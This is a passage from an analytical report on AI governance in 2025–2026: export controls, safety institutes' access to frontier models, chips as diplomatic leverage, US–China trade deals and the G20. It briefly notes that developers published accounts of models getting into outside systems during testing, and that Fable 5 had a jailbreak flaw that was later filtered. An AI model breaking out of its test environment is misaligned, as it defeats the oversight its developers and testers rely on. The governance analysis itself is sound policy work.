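Britain was well placed to get its access back. It has what Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government AI body in the world, and developers value its work. In May, for instance, Microsoft signed testing agreements with the British and American institutes on the same day and gave the British one a broader scope, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

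The EU has less to offer in return. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained a promise of access to Mythos 5 in early June. The American order followed within days.

The international network of AI safety institutes has been less exposed to controls because it has mostly tested open models. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1. They then compared the safety of two other open models, from Mistral and Google, in ten languages. A third exercise, in 2025, covered the risk that AI agents leak sensitive information, commit fraud or hack, and used both open and closed models.

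The network's members wanted to learn why the same test gives different results when different testers run it, and they could use any good model for that. No export control stops a tester in Nairobi from downloading Llama. The network's survival through the disputes of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that controls do not harm testing. A joint test of an unreleased American model would be a much harder case, and the network has not announced one.

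The network has lost some of its original purpose for political reasons. In December 2025 its members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", after Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The network may still grow. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute, and traces the decision to a commitment made in Seoul in 2024. Germany decided four days before the order on Anthropic's models, so the order can't have prompted the decision.

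China has never belonged to the network, although it signed the 2023 summit's declaration. In early 2025 several Chinese universities and laboratories formed their own counterpart to the safety institutes. That March the US put one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List. Americans can still discuss published research with the academy, and political rivalry explains China's absence better than the listing does. Because Chinese developers publish their models' weights, foreign governments can test the models without Chinese help, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

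### Whether American developers may show models to other governments

The text of the American framework might settle whether developers may show a new model to a foreign government, but only officials and a few companies have seen it. In August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a "trusted partner"; the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the matter as unresolved on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph reported the reversal on Britain.

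Executive Order 14409 doesn't forbid sharing a covered model, but other trusted partners get it only after the US government's review. If a developer wants to launch on the thirty-first day, a foreign institute that needs two weeks would have to start during the American review, when even the developer's own staff have limited access, or ask the developer to postpone.

A voluntary framework cannot legally bar anyone from sharing, but Anthropic's conduct suggests that a request is enough to limit it. When it announced Mythos 5.1, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to international partners. The October reversal presumably lets Britain test early again, but a Japanese or French institute still has no published rule to rely on.

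A US order barring a developer from giving European regulators access to a model could conflict with EU law. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model with systemic risk itself and require the developer to provide access, including to source code. The developer would then have to break one set of rules. This conflict hasn't arisen, partly because the Act covers models that developers offer in the EU. Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had little reason to expect a demand from the Commission. In such cases, an American restriction reduces the number of models the European rules cover.

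### Weights, incident records and chips

Developers might refuse to share weights with a foreign institute because sending them abroad could be an export. This concern has mattered little so far because most tests don't need the weights. The British institute tested Mythos 5 with access to the model and some safeguards switched off. Researchers who want to retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, or to study its inner workings, need more access than that. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights could have hindered their research, but BIS never enforced it. Developers still have to consider that the government could send them a private letter like the one Anthropic received.

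Data rules could in principle block the exchange of incident records, because a record may include users' conversations. A European regulator that sent such a record to an American agency would be making a transfer under the GDPR, which allows this through routes such as a binding agreement between public authorities. China is stricter. Its Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval, and a cautious company might apply that rule to foreign safety institutes too.

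The most useful part of a record is what the model did and which safeguard failed, and a company can report both with the names removed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all published accounts of models that got into outside systems during testing, and the British institute has published its 19 cases. No data rule is known to have stopped such an exchange. Secrecy is a larger obstacle, because the American benchmark is classified and the AI Act requires European officials to keep developers' business information confidential.

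Separate chip supplies have not divided the safety tests. A tester judges a model's answers, which are much the same on a Huawei chip as on an Nvidia one, and China's standard consists largely of questions and pass marks. Separate supplies matter more for safeguards built into the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, citing proposals in Congress for chips that report their location. Some researchers hope that governments will use such features to check each other's promises about large training runs. If each side trusts only its own chips, such checks would be much harder to agree on.

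### Security as a condition of access

Controls can also raise standards if a government grants access only to those who protect what they receive. The Diffusion Rule was the largest attempt at this. A foreign company that wanted to build big clusters under its own authorisation would have had to meet the security baseline that US agencies set for their most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many data centres would have improved their security to qualify.

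The June order had more visible results. Anthropic added filters to block the jailbreak before it relaunched Fable 5, and published an assessment of the flaw. It also joined Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in drafting voluntary security standards for frontier models, according to the German Marshall Fund. The gain in safety may have been small, because Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the order also led Anthropic to change its privacy policy so that it can collect users' nationality. If Anthropic collects this information, a future order could cut off foreigners, including testers, while Americans keep their access and have less reason to complain.

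Supporters of this approach want allies to set the conditions together. At a G7 summit in France in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules and shared access to advanced models. The German Marshall Fund argues that Washington needs partners for this because countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential parts of the chip supply chain. It considers international export control groups too slow because they decide by consensus. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a US review agency set up by law, with a path towards allies recognising one another's reviews.

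Most American conditions so far have been designed to prevent theft and diversion. A foreign company could meet all of the Diffusion Rule's security requirements and still release a model without testing it for dangerous behaviour. The AI Act ties testing to the right to sell in Europe, and most leading American developers signed its code without any threat to their supply of chips or models. Mutual recognition would also require the US government to show its tests to allies, because a French regulator, for example, can't accept a pass mark on a benchmark it isn't allowed to see.

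## Access to chips, models and data as a bargaining tool

A government that controls chips or models can offer to keep supplying them to countries that agree to test dangerous models, report incidents or admit inspectors to data centres. The United States has traded access to chips several times since 2025, but mostly for minerals, money and investment.

### When the threat of a cutoff works

Farrell and Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a government can gain power by controlling a network's hub, but that having the hub on its territory is not enough. The government also needs legal authority over the companies that run the hub, and institutions that can give them orders. The United States has both in the case of Nvidia and Anthropic.

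That makes a cutoff possible, but a foreign government will give in only under three conditions. It must lose more from the cutoff than from complying, have no good substitute soon, and believe that access will last if it complies. These conditions fit into one inequality:

p × (1 − s) × V > C

Suppose a country would lose V without access or any substitute, and a substitute would make good a share s of that loss. If the country refuses the supplier's terms, it loses (1 − s) × V. If it complies, it gives up C and keeps access with probability p. Complying therefore saves it p × (1 − s) × V on average, and is worthwhile only if that exceeds C.

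Suppose, using invented figures, that access to chips is worth US$10 billion to a country and that the safety rules the supplier wants would cost it US$3 billion.

| Case | s | p | Expected saving from complying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good substitute | 0.1 | 0.8 | US$7.2 billion | Comply |
| Good substitute | 0.7 | 0.8 | US$2.4 billion | Refuse |
| No good substitute, unreliable supplier | 0.1 | 0.3 | US$2.7 billion | Refuse |

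Iran's experience with SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, involved all three conditions. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and SWIFT again cut off some Iranian banks. This gives any country offered a similar bargain a reason to assume a lower p. Russia and China have built their own bank messaging systems, which raises s.

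The supplier also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Cutting off a large customer costs the supplier's own companies money, and a target that expects those companies to lobby against the cutoff may refuse to give in.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply to spread safety rules. Member countries would commit to regulating their own frontier developers and sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to stopping non-members from undercutting these efforts, for example through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

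Using access to AI technology as a bargaining tool is modelled on civil nuclear trade. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they can get help with nuclear power. Before an American company can export a reactor, American law normally also requires the buyer's government to sign an agreement accepting inspections and giving Washington a say over the spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates went further in 2009 and agreed not to enrich uranium at all.

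In a bargain over AI, a country that wanted 100,000 advanced chips would pass a law requiring safety tests for frontier models and let inspectors check the data centre. The Diffusion Rule also set conditions on access to chips, but they concerned theft and diversion.

### Treaties that tie chips to inspection

Newer proposals would limit AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superhuman AI could kill everyone. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was trained with about 15 times that many operations. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s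 in a declared facility open to inspection. By comparison, the November 2026 rule on rented chips starts at about 758 H100s.

Inspectors would need to know how many chips there were and what they had been used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would record its training data and settings, and inspectors would later rerun a small part of the training from that record to check that the fingerprints matched. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory to prevent secret stockpiles. None of this works yet on the scale of a frontier data centre, and Nvidia's customers would have to accept changes to their chips.

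### Objections and replies

Denying countries access may encourage a substitute supplier, which would weaken the denial. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress required countries buying American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and in 1982 France took over the supply of fuel to its Tarapur reactors. Huawei could similarly supply AI chips to countries that reject American terms. Supporters of Chips for Peace can answer that only a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands can make the most advanced chips and the equipment for them, and that those countries could agree on terms. Such an agreement would help only while Huawei remained behind, so it would have to be made soon.

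Chips also give a supplier less lasting leverage than nuclear fuel does. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, but a customer can keep using delivered chips for several years after a cutoff. The supplier's leverage comes from the customer's need for the next generation of chips, which is much stronger for a frontier developer than for a hospital. A supplier can cut off hosted models and rented chips within hours, which makes the threat of a cutoff stronger but also makes customers more reluctant to depend on them.

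Trust may be the hardest condition to meet. The United States has revised its chip rules almost every year, and in June 2026 it cut off allies' access to two models without notice. A treaty or statute would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, although Iran's case shows a president can leave an agreement that Congress has not approved. Suppliers could deliver chips in instalments as the buyer meets each commitment, so neither side has to trust the other for long.

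Sharing nuclear technology also carried risks. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied, using American heavy water, under a promise of peaceful use. Sharing AI chips could spread dangerous capabilities in the same way if inspections were weak. To address this risk, O'Keefe proposes that members share the benefits of AI without necessarily sharing the means to train frontier models.

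The objection I find most damaging is missing from the nuclear comparison altogether, because it concerns cost.

 

The countries whose compliance matters most would give up the most by complying. Malaysia would lose almost nothing by promising to test frontier models, since it trains none. For China, a promise to stay below a training limit could mean remaining in second place permanently, and no supply of chips would make up for that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted it. Offering chips probably can't bring about a similar bargain between the United States and China, though it could help enforce one on other countries.

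### Chips for rare earths

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. US officials said beforehand that their technology controls were not negotiable, but the Chinese side complained about them anyway. The Trump administration abandoned the US position within a few months of taking office.

In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into cars, missiles and hard drives. A shortage of them forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week in May. In June the two governments agreed that China would release magnets and the United States would lift new restrictions on exports such as chip-design software. In July Washington let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China again, and Commerce Secretary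 Howard Lutnick said on television that this had been part of the magnet deal.

The theory of leverage fits this episode well, with the United States as the target. American factories had no other supplier of magnets, new plants take years to build, and the concession was access to a chip that Nvidia had already weakened for China.

Each government then widened its export controls. On 30 September BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced that foreign-made goods would need its permission if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rule copied the reach of the American rules on chips made abroad. China would decide case by case on uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and suspended both measures for a year. The United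 States also removed one Chinese entity from its list, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025).

Neither rule returned when the year ran out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the subsidiaries rule on hold until 10 January 2027. On the same day as that extension, China gave 16 American entities two more months of relief from its own export controls, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China later extended to 27 January the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Two-month extensions make it hard for manufacturers to plan factories.

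In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. None of the conditions BIS has published for these sales requires a buyer to test the models it trains. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese developers want Nvidia chips badly enough to rent them abroad, but the Chinese government, which would have to make the concessions, wants them to buy Chinese chips and values access to Nvidia's much less than they do.

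| Date | United States gave | China gave | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | H20 sales, chip-design software | Licences for rare-earth magnets | Nothing |
| October–November 2025 | One-year suspension of the subsidiaries rule | One-year suspension of its October rare-earth rules and its ban on three other metals | Nothing |
| December 2025 | H200 sales, for 25% of the proceeds | Nothing | Nothing |
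| September 2026 | Extension of the truce, tariff cuts | Extension of the truce, tariff cuts | A dialogue and an incident channel, as a separate item |
| November 2026 | Two more months without the subsidiaries rule | Two more months of its own suspensions | A statement on military AI, as a separate item |

### Safety on the same agenda

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said such talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That would make the talks worthwhile for the United States even if China conceded nothing.

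China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials could therefore have traded chips for safety commitments, but the published results show no sign that they did. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington that month, and no item depends on another. The truce and the tariff cuts, on US$30 billion of goods, are the fifth item, and the AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents are the seventh.

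The US and China agreed to a superintelligence dialogue and an incident channel, but the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that doesn't want stricter rules for itself is unlikely to use its leverage to get them from others.

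The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Bessent nevertheless announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to a narrower version in 2024, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

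China did not ask for relief from the chip rule in return for agreeing to the military statement, and the United States did not offer any. This is most likely because the statement required very little of either side, since neither has said it wants machines to start wars and there is no inspection. Governments can reach agreements like this without leverage. Limits on training or compulsory tests before release would require far more of them.

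### What the Gulf paid for chips

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country changing its behaviour to get American chips. G42, the Emirati company now building the Abu Dhabi campus, promised in 2023 to phase out Chinese hardware, and its investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion in G42 under a binding agreement, backed by both governments, that covered security and the "responsible" development of AI. The agreement's full terms are not public, but it came closer than any other deal to making access to chips conditional on safety commitments.

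In 2025 the Emirates agreed to align their security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those they build at home. The American negotiators chose to seek investment when the conditions for leverage were all present, because the Emirates had plenty of money, no comparable supplier and good reason to think that Washington wanted the business.

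### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring allies into one supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The United States wants their help in reducing China's hold on critical minerals.

The EU joined in late June 2026, less than two weeks after the order on Anthropic's models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's chip-making machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal guarantee.

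Europe thus gave its support before it had secured anything in return. It gave up little, because the declaration is not legally binding, as Tao (2026) reports in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in encouraging European doubts, but it took the French criticism that the plan would "colonize Europe" from Euronews.

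In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The United States and nine partners still signed a declaration, which sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. The ten signatories are fewer than half of the 24 members Washington had expected in June.

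None of the reported terms deals with testing models or limiting what they can do. "Security" here means protection against theft, sabotage and dependence on China. Europe is worried about its freedom to regulate, which suggests that the pact could even weaken safety rules if Washington used it to argue against parts of the AI Act.

### Trusted partners

Allies asked for access to the most capable American models throughout the summer of 2026. During the June cutoff, the British government requested an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models.

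The scheme would need membership terms, but the governments have not published any. The terms could include safety requirements, such as testing models before release or sharing what a country's institute finds. When Washington lifted the June order, however, Anthropic made the concessions, and allies regained access without making any public promises.

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models that are best at finding software flaws. American leverage is strongest with these models, because a European company that needs a chatbot can use Kimi K3 or DeepSeek, but a cyber defence agency has no equal substitute for Mythos 5. Reiners argues that Washington should guarantee access instead, because uncertainty drives Europeans towards Chinese and European models. In the inequality, a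 guarantee would raise p and slow the growth of s. Washington could no longer cut off access suddenly, but it would have more to bargain with.

Europe has had more success by withholding data, since its courts' rulings on transfers led the United States to limit its surveillance. The Commission could not easily use data transfers to get AI safety rules, because the GDPR ties an adequacy decision to the protection of personal data. The Court of Justice could annul a decision that the Commission had granted or refused on the basis of model testing.

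### Miami and the Manchester Compact

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may decide the future of their truce. The subsidiaries rule and the mineral ban both return in January unless the governments extend the suspensions. The governments could therefore bargain over both, and over licences under the rule on rented chips. Bessent has said he expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has publicly proposed linking that exchange to chips.

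China may also see little need to make concessions in return for American restraint. Analysts told Reuters that Trump had gained little from his three summits with Xi in 2026 (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

Britain will take over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

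Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but his announcement does not mention chips or access to models. Britain could not promise either, since it makes few advanced chips and the leading models are American or Chinese. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his pitch as that of an honest broker. The offer may attract countries without good testers of their own, but those countries are not building frontier models.

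The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU, so most of the governments that control the chip supply will be at its Miami summit. Taiwan, which makes the chips, is not a member. Washington has asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan, so Burnham may have to settle for voluntary commitments. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the summit. If Washington ever wanted to add a safety condition to its chip licences, it could take one from those standards.
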